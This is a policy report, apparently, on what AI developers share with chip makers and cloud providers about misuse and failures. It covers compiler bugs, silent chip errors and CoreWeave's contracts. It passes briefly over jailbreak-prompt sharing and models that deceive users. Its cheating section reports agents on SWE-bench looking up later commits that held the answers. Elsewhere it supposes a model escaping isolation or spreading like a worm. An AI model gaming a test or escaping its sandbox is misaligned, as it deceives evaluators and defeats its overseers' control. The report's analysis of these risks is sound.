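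| Category | Examples | Likely use to a compute provider |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Prompts that defeat safeguards; poisoned training data | Small, unless it also hosts models |
| Threats | Suspected attackers, their methods and technical indicators | Large, since it can search its customer records and network logs |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or to act autonomously | Some, for deciding how heavily to guard the servers |

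Members may use what they receive for nine purposes, all of which must serve safety or security: detecting threats, developing models safely, preparing for incidents, evaluating models, improving safeguards, doing safety research, writing internal guidance, monitoring for misuse, and finding weaknesses in their own systems. Amazon could not, for example, use a rival's account of a weakness to win over that rival's customers.

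Little has been published about the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026, states that members have shared security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of prompts that defeat safeguards. The Forum has also used shared material to develop guidance and test data for requests that could serve either legitimate or dangerous research. Neither this update nor the Forum's May brief gives the number of exchanges, names the companies that contributed or describes an attack that a warning prevented. An outside assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), called the details of implementation and use "unclear", and the Forum's later posts clarify them only a little.

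Some evidence from outside the Forum suggests that members use the agreement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), which relies on people familiar with the matter, reports that the three companies share information through the Forum to detect distillation. Consistent with this, OpenAI said in September that it had told the Forum about the encryption trick.

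Most compute providers have no access to this exchange. Amazon and Meta were the last of the six members to join, in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum. Nvidia, Oracle and CoreWeave, a cloud company that specializes in renting out AI chips, were not on the list of members in May 2026. The Forum plans to expand, starting with frontier AI companies. That might eventually bring in SpaceX, but probably not CoreWeave at first, because it doesn't train frontier models.

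Nvidia leads its own group, the Open Secure AI Alliance. More than thirty companies joined it in July 2026, but OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not, as Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*. Microsoft, IBM and Dell did join, according to Sweezy (2026) in *NVIDIA Rallies Major Tech Giants For Open Secure AI Alliance*. The alliance aims to build open tools for defending against attacks. It could let Nvidia hear about misuse from other companies, but not directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. Microsoft belongs to both the alliance and the Forum, but the Forum's rules presumably prevent it from passing on what other Forum members tell it.

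### From a member's AI team to its cloud business

Amazon, Google and Microsoft take part in the Forum as developers, but each also has a large cloud business. If OpenAI told the Forum about a group of fraudulent accounts, Amazon's AI researchers would learn of it. It is less clear whether AWS could then check its own customers for the same group.

The list of permitted uses seems to allow this. It restricts what a member may use the information for, but the published version does not restrict which department may use it. One permitted use is improving systems that detect "unauthorized access, or potential misuse", which would cover a search for the group among Bedrock customers. A search among customers who only rent ordinary servers might count as threat detection, which is also permitted. Both searches would serve the agreement's stated purpose of protecting people from misuse.

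There are also reasons to doubt that it happens. The Forum says it brings together the teams working directly on technical solutions, and those teams may not include the people who investigate fraud at AWS. It lists Google's member as Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, although it often just writes "Google" on its other pages. Members have also agreed to confidentiality protections, and a company might hesitate to give a rival information that could spread through a cloud business with thousands of employees. The Forum's published descriptions of the agreement don't mention the members' cloud businesses, so outsiders can't tell how members have settled this.

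### What model hosts pass back

Cloud platforms that resell models also look for abuse, and they vary in how much they tell the developer. On Bedrock, AWS rather than Anthropic now monitors Claude's strongest public models, and it doesn't share the stored text. AWS's April policy let it share anonymized filter counts, which might show Anthropic that suspicious requests were increasing but wouldn't help identify the accounts responsible.

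On Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic can receive flagged prompts, but Microsoft knows who the customers are. If Anthropic recognized a distillation campaign there, it would probably need Microsoft's help to find out who was behind it.

Amazon and Anthropic could connect related accounts on Bedrock in two ways. Amazon could give Anthropic its customers' internet addresses and payment details, but many customers chose Bedrock because it kept their data from the model's developer. Alternatively, Anthropic could give Amazon the addresses and payment patterns of accounts it had banned, and Amazon could search for matches and close them. The second way exposes far less about innocent customers, and Anthropic said in February that it was sending indicators in that direction.

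Anthropic's published totals may be incomplete because they count the exchanges that Anthropic observed, and it cannot observe traffic on Bedrock. Either the cloud companies supplied figures for their own platforms, or the totals leave out part of the campaigns.

### How strong the evidence is

Developers publish precise counts of misuse but almost no figures on what they share with suppliers. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges that passed through one data-cleaning program at Zhipu, a Chinese developer, in ten days. It doesn't say how many warnings it sent to cloud companies, how many accounts they closed as a result or how long the warnings took to reach them. Without these figures, readers can't tell whether "sharing technical indicators" with cloud providers means an automatic daily feed or a single email.

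The Forum, OpenAI and Bloomberg's sources all describe leading developers sharing misuse data with each other, so this practice is well established. The evidence that Anthropic gave indicators to cloud providers is weaker. It is a single sentence from Anthropic, which was calling for a coordinated response at the time and had reason to appear cooperative. The statement is still probably true, because the proxy services used stolen credit cards, which gave the cloud companies their own reasons to want the information.

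There is little public evidence that developers regularly tell their cloud providers about other kinds of misuse. The public record is a poor guide to private sharing, because naming a partner could alert the people under investigation or annoy the partner's customers. There is also no public sign that developers send misuse data to chip makers. They may in fact share little with them, since a chip maker such as Nvidia could do very little with a list of fraudulent Claude accounts.

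## Which failure data developers pass to suppliers

Developers have a practical reason to tell suppliers about some failures, because a chip maker can replace a faulty chip and a compiler's maintainers can correct its bugs. Bug reports, unlike warnings about a fraudster, can also leave out customers entirely. This suggests that developers share failure data with a supplier when the supplier controls the part that needs fixing and the report reveals little about users. Most of the public cases fit this hypothesis. The exceptions mainly involve failures that a developer can work around on its own, or reports that would reveal the developer's own secrets.

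### The compiler bug behind some of Claude's bad answers

In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the problem to three separate faults, whose overlap produced a confusing mix of complaints. One was in XLA, the compiler that turns a developer's code into instructions for Google's TPUs.

Claude writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and Anthropic's software picks one at random from the likely ones. On TPUs the model runs across many chips, so finding the most likely tokens takes some coordination. To save time, Anthropic used an operation called approximate top-k, which finds the highest-ranked tokens quickly but may get the lowest-ranked ones wrong. Such mistakes should hardly matter, because the software would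 almost never pick those tokens. But under some conditions the operation returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token.

Anthropic had already noticed in December 2024 that the most likely token sometimes went missing at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token, and had added a workaround. By August 2025 it had found the cause, a mismatch in rounding. Anthropic's code computed probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some operations to more precise 32-bit numbers. For example, suppose the top token's probability is 0.3128, which rounds to 0.3125 in 16 bits. If one step records the maximum as 0.3128, and the next keeps only tokens whose 16-bit value reaches that maximum, the top token is dropped. The compiler was working as designed, since the setting that allows the extra precision is on by default.

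Anthropic rewrote its code to fix the mismatch and, in late August, removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a compiler bug in approximate top-k. The bug was hard to diagnose because it occurred only with certain batch sizes and model configurations, and it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether the engineers had debugging tools running.

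Anthropic eventually gave the engineers who had developed the algorithm a minimal program that reproduced the bug. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors, which the engineers could use for comparison. A program like this can run on made-up numbers, so Anthropic doesn't have to share anyone's conversations with Claude. The postmortem shows the program in a screenshot of a Slack message, so Anthropic may have reported the bug by chat rather than through a formal channel.

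Anthropic shared the program with Google even though Google is also a competitor. Google could learn a little from the program about how Anthropic selects tokens, but Anthropic soon published the same details. Anthropic switched to an exact version of the operation without waiting for a corrected compiler. The exact version took much less compute than it once had, and Anthropic accepted a small loss of efficiency.

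Strict privacy rules can delay a bug report that would itself contain no private data, because a developer must diagnose a failure before it can report it precisely. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback, so the engineers could not examine many of the bad answers that would have helped them find the bugs. Anthropic's standard tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from a single mistake.

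### The two faults that were Anthropic's own

The largest of the three faults was a routing error in which Anthropic's software sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The remaining fault was a bad configuration on Anthropic's TPU servers that occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

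Google's chips were involved in the second of these, but Google had nothing to repair. Anthropic corrected its routing and undid the configuration change.

The routing error complicates the hypothesis a little, because it also reached customers of the two model hosts. It affected up to 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and less than 0.0004% on Google's cloud. When Anthropic published the postmortem, it had finished the fix on Google's cloud and was still rolling it out on Bedrock. AWS operates Bedrock, so it presumably had to know about the fix, although the mistake was Anthropic's. But it needed the information because it sells Claude and its customers were getting bad answers, not because it supplies servers.

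### Chips that silently compute wrong answers

Hardware often fails when developers train models on thousands of chips. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 graphics processors (GPUs), interruptions occurred about every three hours. Most hardware faults are easy to notice because a machine crashes or an error counter goes up. Silent data corruption is harder to notice because a chip gets a calculation wrong without signaling an error, and the software continues with the wrong number.

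ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, trains large language models on its own clusters. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which its engineers started ten training runs from the same saved copy of a model. In six of them the loss, a measure of the model's errors, suddenly jumped at different points, and in others it stayed normal. A mistake in the code would usually show up at the same place in every run, so the engineers took the machines offline to look for a defective GPU. In such cases they usually suspect their own software first, and can spend days or weeks looking for a bug that isn't there.

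Several companies have published failure rates. Meta (2025) gives one for its devices, and *LLM-PRISM* (2026) collects figures from Meta's and Google's training runs. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a detection system that ByteDance ran during training.

| Company | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Silent faults across its devices | About 1 per 1,000 devices |
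| Meta | Interruptions from silent errors in Llama 3 training | 6 in 54 days |
| Google | Silent errors in Gemini training | One every week or two |
| ByteDance | Confirmed incidents in 35 million GPU-hours | 18, involving 13 GPUs |

The figures in the last two rows are closer than they look. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs would take nearly five months to reach 35 million GPU-hours, and 18 incidents in that time is about one every eight days. Meta's count of interruptions probably understates silent errors, because most silent errors don't interrupt training. Only three of ByteDance's 18 incidents caused a visible training failure.

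Testing chips before deployment does not catch every fault. Zheng and colleagues found that a quarter of the faults appeared in these tests, while 40% appeared only after about a year of use. When ByteDance repeated the computation that had triggered the alert, some defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time, but one did so only about once in a hundred million tries.

### What gets back to the chip maker

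Customers return many faulty chips. Warranty Week's *U.S. Semiconductor Warranty Expenses* (2026) reports that Nvidia paid $894 million in warranty claims in 2025, up from $81 million in 2024. The figures cover all of Nvidia's products and all kinds of defect, and Nvidia also sold far more chips, so they are weak evidence about silent errors. But customers must be telling Nvidia, directly or through resellers, that many parts have failed.

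Customers may return faulty chips with very little explanation. Athavale and Fish (2024), in *Ecosystem Collaboration & Better Data Will Solve Silent Data Corruption*, draw on a discussion with engineers from Google, Microsoft and Arm. They write that customers just exchange faulty chips for replacements, and that manufacturers have no incentive to address the underlying cause. They suggest, as one remedy, making the manufacturer pay back fifty times the price of the chip. They also want much more fault data that companies can share and study. They wrote for Synopsys, which sells chip design tools and would benefit if manufacturers spent more on the problem, but the engineers on their panel came from companies that buy chips as well as from one that designs them.

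Nvidia has begun to collect fault data automatically. Its Fleet Intelligence service became generally available in May 2026, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026). A small program on each server sends readings to Nvidia's cloud. Nvidia says the program collects only data about the machine, and that the service will continuously gather anonymous fault signals from all customers who install it, to help predict failures. Nvidia's *Data Collection Rationale* lists temperatures, clock speeds, memory errors and software versions, along with each GPU's serial number, which Nvidia uses for warranty claims and returns.

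This fits the hypothesis well, since Nvidia can repair or replace the part without learning anything about what users typed. The readings do reveal some information about the machines' operator, including network addresses. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* notes that the software can also detect where the chips are. That may put off some operators, and Nvidia has made the service voluntary.

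The service would probably miss many silent errors, though. When Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones, the error counters, clock speeds and temperatures looked the same. Standard hardware tools caught only 30% of the 40 defective GPUs that ByteDance had found. In a separate test, Lei and colleagues ran the vendor's diagnostics for hours on eight faulty machines and caught two. All eight had passed stress tests before ByteDance put them to work, so their faults were unusually hard to detect. One GPU that had failed a diagnostic passed every test after a restart, then failed again a month later. A manufacturer that tested it during that month could have sent it back as healthy.

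Developers often have the best evidence of a silent error, the computation that went wrong, but sharing it is awkward. Zheng and colleagues say that a reliable diagnosis requires the exact model, saved training state and data that triggered the fault. These reveal little or nothing about people using the finished product, but they are among a developer's most valuable secrets. The chip maker may also supply the developer's competitors or train models of its own.

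The developer can get around this by cutting the evidence down, as Anthropic did with the compiler bug. ByteDance repeats a failed computation until it has isolated the small program that goes wrong. Lei and colleagues traced one fault to a single type of instruction on unit 94 of one chip. The chip's maker could use a finding that specific without seeing ByteDance's training data. ByteDance has evidently had some contact with a chip maker about such faults, because Zheng and colleagues cite "vendor analysis" suggesting that heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. They do not say whether the vendor received the chips, the logs or the failing computations.

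When a developer rents chips, the compute provider is the intermediary between it and the manufacturer. Google Cloud's *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* describes tools that customers can use to compare hardware health with the progress of their jobs and to report faults. The provider may also notice a faulty machine before the customer does. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025), researchers from Harvard and AWS studied machines that a cloud platform's automatic checks had already removed from service. A provider could return such a machine to its manufacturer without a customer report, but the manufacturer would then not know which computation had failed.

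A failure report can also name the wrong part as the cause. Vashishtha (2026), in *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back by their release*, describes running an update to firmware, the software built into hardware. The update stopped itself because too many machines were restarting badly, but a known hardware fault had already left those machines stuck for hours, and the update only made it visible. Had the failure been reported to the firmware's makers, they would have looked for a bug that did not exist. Such mistakes support the Frontier Model Forum's warning about information without context, and they are a reason to include a record of what the machine was doing before the failure.

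Chip makers and their large customers work together on hardware reliability in general. Meta says it joined Google, Microsoft, Arm, AMD, Nvidia and Intel in 2023 to define test methods and measurements for more resilient servers. The Open Compute Project's *Computing's Hidden Menace* describes the same seven companies asking academics for research proposals on silent errors. Google and Microsoft train frontier models, so some frontier developers are involved, but sharing test methods is different from telling a manufacturer which of its chips failed and how.

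### Flaws in software tools

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in March 2023 after a bug let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. The bug, which may also have exposed some subscribers' payment details, was in redis-py, an open-source library that programs use to connect to a database. In its public account of the outage, OpenAI says it contacted the library's maintainers with a patch as soon as it identified the bug.

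The failure exposed users' data, but the maintainers did not need to see any of it to understand how the library could return one person's data to another. OpenAI had also written the patch itself, though the maintainers controlled what went into the next release. A company that fixes only its own copy of an open-source program has to reapply the fix whenever the program changes, so it has a good reason to send the fix to the maintainers even if nobody requires it. In other cases, a contract may require notice of a security incident, or a law may require a report about a flawed component.

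Unlike an ordinary bug report, a detailed report of a security flaw can help attackers until the maker releases a fix. The developer therefore has to tell the maker privately and everyone else later, so some recent reports may not be public yet.

### Deception and cheating

Developers treat harmful model behavior differently. When a model deceives its users or cheats on a task, its developer may describe this in a system card, a document that many developers publish with a new model. The developer may also let outside evaluators, such as METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, test the model. Sidhu and colleagues note that California requires developers to report some deceptive behavior to a state office. None of these recipients supplies the developer's chips or software. The hypothesis predicts this because a supplier could not correct the model.

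Cheating is a partial exception, because a model often cheats by exploiting a weakness in somebody's software. In September 2025 a researcher at Meta, which develops its own AI models, reported such a weakness to the maintainers of SWE-bench, a widely used test in which AI agents fix real bugs from open-source projects. Agents could look up later changes to a project, which sometimes contained the answer, and models including Claude and Alibaba's Qwen had done so. The report gave the maintainers evidence they could use to close the loophole. However, the maintainers are tooling providers only in a loose sense, and Meta was reporting on other companies' models as well as on the test.

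The same event can therefore produce two kinds of failure data, one about the model's tendency to cheat, which its developer would need to correct, and one about the loophole, which whoever runs the test would need to fix. Compute providers could be in a similar position to the test operator. If a model broke out of isolation software that a cloud company maintains, the company would need to know how the model got out, although it could not correct the model's tendency to try.

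### When a developer can manage without the supplier

The December 2024 episode is a possible counterexample to the hypothesis. Anthropic knew that the most likely token sometimes disappeared on Google's chips, and it could have reported this without exposing any users. Yet Anthropic's postmortem mentions working with Google's engineers only on the later bug. Anthropic may have asked them in December and left this out. If it did not ask, that was probably because its workaround seemed to have solved the problem. The engineers who wrote the compiler would probably have recognized the rounding mismatch quickly, and an earlier conversation might have led them to the later bug before it reached users.

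Developers can also work around faulty chips before diagnosing them. ByteDance can resume training within an hour by removing the suspect machines, and it finds the defective GPU afterward. At that point a developer mostly needs a replacement. A detailed account of the fault would be more useful to the manufacturer and to other customers with the same chips than to the developer, who would have to prepare it.

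Anthropic no longer needed a compiler fix once it had switched to the exact operation, but it still shared the program that reproduced the bug. Its engineers had already done most of the work of creating that program, because they needed to isolate the bug to understand what was wrong with Claude.

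## What compute contracts oblige a developer to report

As far as outsiders can tell, Anthropic gave Google its compiler test program because it suited both companies. A contract could require such reports and set what the supplier may do with them. Developers and compute providers rarely publish their contracts. The best exception is CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with OpenAI for bare-metal machines, on which OpenAI runs its own software. The two chief executives signed it in May 2025, and CoreWeave filed it with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The confidentiality terms made even the agreement's existence secret, and CoreWeave needed OpenAI's consent to file it. The public copy omits passages that CoreWeave considers private and unimportant to investors.

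### What OpenAI must tell CoreWeave

Clause 4(c) of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave comes closest to a general duty to report. If OpenAI learns of a security incident affecting CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information, it must make commercially reasonable efforts to notify CoreWeave as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours. It must also help with any investigation. CoreWeave pays for that help unless OpenAI's security failures caused the incident.

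This duty covers only security incidents, defined as the loss or exposure of the other company's confidential information, or an intrusion into certain facilities of CoreWeave's subcontractors. Using ChatGPT to write fake invoices would not count. Even a theft of OpenAI's model weights from the rented machines might not count, because the weights are OpenAI's own confidential information. On a strict reading, OpenAI would have to report the theft only if the thief had also reached something of CoreWeave's. OpenAI would probably report it anyway to get CoreWeave's help in tracing the intruder.

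An AI model that broke into CoreWeave's systems by itself would be harder to classify, because the definition refers to access by an "unauthorized party" and lawyers could dispute whether OpenAI's own model is one.

OpenAI has a firmer duty under clause 4(b). If it probes CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses, it must promptly give CoreWeave the results. But those results normally become CoreWeave's confidential information, so OpenAI can't freely warn other cloud companies that may have the same weaknesses.

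Clause 2(c) leaves the two companies to agree on a ticketing system for ordinary hardware faults. OpenAI has a strong incentive to open a ticket when it needs a machine repaired, but the published text does not require it to identify the computation that went wrong. A chip maker would need that information to diagnose a silent error.

The contract uses the term "Reportable Event" in clause 11(c) to mean that OpenAI cannot pay its fees, or expects to be unable to pay them at some point in the next four months. The term has nothing to do with safety. OpenAI must notify CoreWeave in writing if such an event is reasonably likely. According to another clause, CoreWeave relies on lenders in order to provide the service, and those lenders would presumably want early warning of a missed payment.

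The published text contains no general duty to report misuse by end users. Clause 3(b) comes closest. If OpenAI learns that a user has caused it to violate the agreement, it must make commercially reasonable efforts to suspend that user's access to the service within a reasonable time. OpenAI does not have to tell CoreWeave about the suspension or the reason for it. It is also unclear whether the clause covers the public, because a "user" is anyone who accesses OpenAI's environment on the machines. That could include ChatGPT subscribers, or only the engineers and companies that work in the environment directly.

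Pharmaceutical and defense contracts contain broader reporting duties than this, so lawyers know how to write them. CoreWeave's contract doesn't include one, either because CoreWeave didn't ask for it or because it asked and didn't get it.

### What CoreWeave could do with misuse data

If OpenAI caught the invoice fraudsters using ChatGPT and volunteered their IP addresses and account details to CoreWeave, CoreWeave could do very little with that information.

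CoreWeave could not search OpenAI's data for more of the ring's activity. Clause 4(a) bars CoreWeave from accessing or using that data unless a law, a subpoena or a binding official demand requires it. In that case, CoreWeave must first notify OpenAI in writing and help it seek a protective order. Under clause 4(d), CoreWeave has "no obligation (or right)" to assess the data for information subject to specific legal requirements. CoreWeave must also follow a zero retention policy, so there should be no old copies to search.

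Clause 4(i) restricts even the records CoreWeave may keep about how the machines run. CoreWeave can measure things like uptime, error rates and capacity use, but only to track its own performance. It would therefore have some of the measurements that Heim and colleagues want providers to use for verification, but using them to check on OpenAI would probably break the contract.

CoreWeave might find the same fraudsters among its other customers. But if OpenAI had shared the addresses in confidence, the confidentiality clause would let CoreWeave use them only for purposes of the agreement, which don't include screening other customers. OpenAI could solve this by giving permission, for which a one-line email would probably be enough.

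Clause 9(c) also bars CoreWeave from terminating the contract because OpenAI or its users broke the law or violated CoreWeave's acceptable use policy (the list of things customers may not do with the service). CoreWeave's only remedy is an indemnity, which means that if a third party, such as a victim of the fraud, sues CoreWeave, OpenAI takes over the defense and pays. The contract sets no cap on what OpenAI might owe for unlawful use, so OpenAI has a financial reason to control misuse. But CoreWeave gets nothing from the indemnity unless somebody sues, and by then the misuse may have gone on for months.

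Clause 2(d) lists the grounds for a temporary suspension:

- a court or law enforcement order that expressly requires it
- a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave
- a planned outage that both companies have agreed to
- an event outside anyone's reasonable control, such as a natural disaster

Clause 11(a) adds unpaid bills. Neither clause mentions misuse, or an emergency in which OpenAI's software is attacking other computers. The contract defines "malicious code", including worms, but its published body never uses the term again. CoreWeave's older contract with Meta uses the same definition in a ban on putting such code on the machines. The ban may have moved to OpenAI's copy of the acceptable use policy, or OpenAI may have negotiated its removal while the definition stayed in the contract.

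In Heim and colleagues' example of a worm-like AI system, CoreWeave could wait for an order or argue that a worm is an event beyond anyone's control. It could also shut the system down and resolve the legal dispute afterwards. That would be risky, because OpenAI could sue for breach of contract and might argue that a deliberate shutdown was willful misconduct, for which the contract does not limit damages.

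There is one quicker route, because the contract's security standards apparently allow CoreWeave to suspend the service when OpenAI asks. OpenAI could identify the dangerous machines and have CoreWeave isolate them, much as in the playbook that O'Brien and colleagues proposed. This would work well if OpenAI wanted the machines stopped, but it wouldn't help if OpenAI disagreed that there was a problem or was slow to admit one.

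A regulator could also make it possible to act on misuse data. The proposal that compute providers enforce rules on developers conflicts with clause 9(c), but CoreWeave may suspend the service to obey a binding demand from an agency that oversees it. Under this contract, a warning from OpenAI to such an agency might achieve more than one sent directly to CoreWeave.

### What the missing pages could change

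CoreWeave redacted the list of claims that OpenAI must indemnify. The clause on liability limits is the only visible evidence that the list covers unlawful use. CoreWeave also redacted the number of days OpenAI has to report a payment problem, at least one sentence after the payment clause, and CoreWeave's own deadline for reporting a security incident to OpenAI. In several places, a redaction appears in a list between "this Agreement" and the order forms, which suggests that the two companies have another contract whose name they want to keep private. That contract might contain reporting duties, although from the surrounding text it seems more likely to cover joint development work and intellectual property.

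The missing attachments are a bigger gap. The filing lists six, including the acceptable use policy, the security standards and a data processing agreement, but reproduces none. An attachment normally overrides the body of the contract where the two conflict. An acceptable use policy can require customers to report violations, and if the attached one does, OpenAI owes CoreWeave some misuse data. We can't determine this from CoreWeave's public policy, because OpenAI's contract refers to the attached version and excludes terms that CoreWeave publishes online. Even if the attached policy requires reporting, clause 9(c) appears to prevent CoreWeave from terminating the contract over a violation.

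This is also only one contract, for one kind of service. A provider that sells a full cloud service is more involved in what its customer runs and may ask for more information. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave's AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports that CoreWeave has a multiyear, multibillion-dollar contract with Anthropic too, but the companies did not disclose the precise financial terms, and there is no public information on whether the other terms resemble those in OpenAI's contract.

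### Meta's older contract

CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* with Meta dates from December 2023, seventeen months before its agreement with OpenAI, and has the same basic layout. Several clauses begin almost identically in both, but the Meta versions are more favorable to CoreWeave.

| Subject | OpenAI, May 2025 | Meta, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Security incidents the developer must report | Those affecting CoreWeave's services, systems or confidential information, within 72 hours | Any security incident, promptly; unauthorized access to its own account, immediately |
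| Records of how the developer uses the service | Only to track CoreWeave's own performance | Allowed for any internal purpose, if they don't identify the developer |
| Suspension to protect CoreWeave's network | Not among the listed grounds | At CoreWeave's sole discretion |
| Violation of the acceptable use policy | Indemnity only, no termination | A breach of contract, and grounds for termination if it is material and Meta doesn't fix it |
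| Misuse by end users | No general duty to report | No general duty to report |

Meta's contract also defines a security incident more broadly, to include unauthorized access to either company's confidential information. If someone stole Meta's model weights from CoreWeave's machines, Meta would have to tell CoreWeave "promptly". The contract sets no deadline in hours, but that may well mean less than three days.

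CoreWeave also reserves the right to access information and disclose it to a government body when necessary to deal with fraud or security problems, usually after giving Meta notice. This power is probably limited to account records and similar information, because under another clause CoreWeave may access the data Meta puts on the machines only to provide the service or obey the law. If CoreWeave discovers a security incident, it generally needs Meta's written approval before telling any third party, including its other customers.

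This contract gives CoreWeave more power to act on misuse data. If Meta reported that an intruder was moving from its machines toward other parts of the network, CoreWeave could cut the connection at once without going to court. If Meta kept allowing unlawful use, CoreWeave could threaten to terminate and demand the fees for the rest of the term. But the contract gives CoreWeave no stronger claim to receive misuse data, because Meta, like OpenAI, has no general duty to report that its users are committing fraud.

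The differences probably reflect both technology and bargaining power. Meta's contract covers a broader set of cloud services, and customers who share such services can harm each other more easily than customers with their own machines, which would explain the wider suspension right. But CoreWeave seems to have given up the right to terminate over unlawful use because a very large customer insisted. A developer that spends billions on training and serving its models can't accept the risk that its supplier will shut them down because one user among hundreds of millions broke the law.

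### Standard cloud terms

AWS's standard customer agreement has long allowed the company to suspend an account if the customer's use poses a security risk, might be fraudulent or could expose AWS to liability. A customer that learns one of its users is breaking the rules must suspend that user, and AWS's acceptable use policy requires customers to help fix violations. Google Cloud's standard terms require customers to report unauthorized use of their accounts.

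These terms give a cloud provider plenty of power to act on a problem it knows about, but they do less to make sure it finds out. A small company that runs a chatbot on AWS must cut off a fraudster, but that duty doesn't require it to report him. A separate duty to report unauthorized use may not cover a paying customer who uses his own account to commit a crime.

The standard terms are also poor evidence of what Anthropic must tell Amazon or Google, because companies that buy tens of billions of dollars of computing power negotiate their own contracts. CoreWeave's agreement with OpenAI, for example, differs greatly from the terms other customers sign.

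### SpaceX's right to walk away

SpaceX can act on bad news about Anthropic much more simply, by ending the contract without giving a reason. According to the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quotes, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either company can terminate on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) gives the same terms.

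SpaceX later amended its prospectus to state that the right to give notice begins after an initial three months, according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described the deal as a 180-day lease with 90-day cancellation after that. The two descriptions agree if he was counting the first notice period as part of the 180 days. Either way, Anthropic's guaranteed supply was far shorter than three years. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* notes that the short term lets SpaceX take the machines back if it needs them for Grok.

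The agreements have since grown. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion, though the companies can reduce or cancel that amount under certain conditions. SpaceX's deals with Google and with Reflection AI, another developer, have similar exit clauses, according to IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

Commentators have mostly discussed the exit right as a way to raise prices. IT之家 reports that the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya argued SpaceX could cancel during a shortage and make Anthropic sign again at two or three times the price. Musk replied that the clause also puts SpaceX at risk, because it would lose revenue if computing power became cheap and plentiful.

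The same clause would let SpaceX leave because it disliked how people were misusing Claude. Like any other way of cutting off a whole account, this would stop legitimate use along with the misuse. It would also be slower, and a dangerous system could do a lot of damage in 90 days. Before sending SpaceX an alarming report, Anthropic also has to consider that SpaceX can cancel for any reason, including a commercial one.

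In posts that Willison quotes, Musk also claimed that SpaceX had the right to "reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm ...". Willison assumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new supply chain risk for Anthropic. Euronews (2026) and Fortune (2026) noted that the condition was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. If it does, SpaceX would need some way to find out what Claude had done. Neither the posts nor the quoted parts of the prospectus mention a duty on Anthropic to report, so SpaceX might have to rely on news coverage to learn about the harm.

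Musk's posts do describe one case of a developer briefing a compute provider about safety. He said that before agreeing to lease the Colossus data center to Anthropic, he spent a lot of time with senior people at the company to understand how they make sure Claude is good for humanity, and was impressed. The briefing apparently influenced his decision, but it seems to have dealt with Anthropic's general practices, and a briefing before signing does not replace continuing reports about what goes wrong afterward.

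### What developers require of their own customers

Developers ask their customers for much more information than CoreWeave can ask of OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial terms require business customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information that help it enforce its usage policy, including requests to verify the customer's identity and its use of Claude. If a company's account started sending thousands of suspicious invoice emails, Anthropic could ask for an explanation, and refusing would itself breach the terms.

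The published part of OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does not require OpenAI to provide information about its users. OpenAI does promise that it has identified itself accurately and hasn't knowingly given CoreWeave false information about itself or its users. CoreWeave can request details about a security incident that affects it, but not about who is using ChatGPT or what for.

Part of the reason is that CoreWeave cannot suspend a single ChatGPT user the way Anthropic can suspend a single customer. Anthropic also has many customers and can do without an uncooperative one, whereas a compute provider may depend on a handful of developers for most of its income.

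That advantage has limits, because Anthropic's customers can leave easily too. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it must pay regardless of how much its customers use Claude. Many of those customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, so Anthropic could lose substantial revenue if its questions annoy a large customer. Anthropic has been trying to move large companies into multiyear contracts with minimum payments by offering lower prices. A customer that commits to spending that much is also in a strong position to negotiate which questions it has to answer, as OpenAI may have done with CoreWeave.

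## Why firms keep safety information from their suppliers

OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave does not require it to report most misuse. Without such a requirement, a developer will presumably tell a supplier only what it expects to benefit from sharing. Economists have studied this decision for more than twenty years, mostly for shops and manufacturers. In their standard model, the buyer is better off withholding information from its supplier.

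### Li's model of a shared supplier

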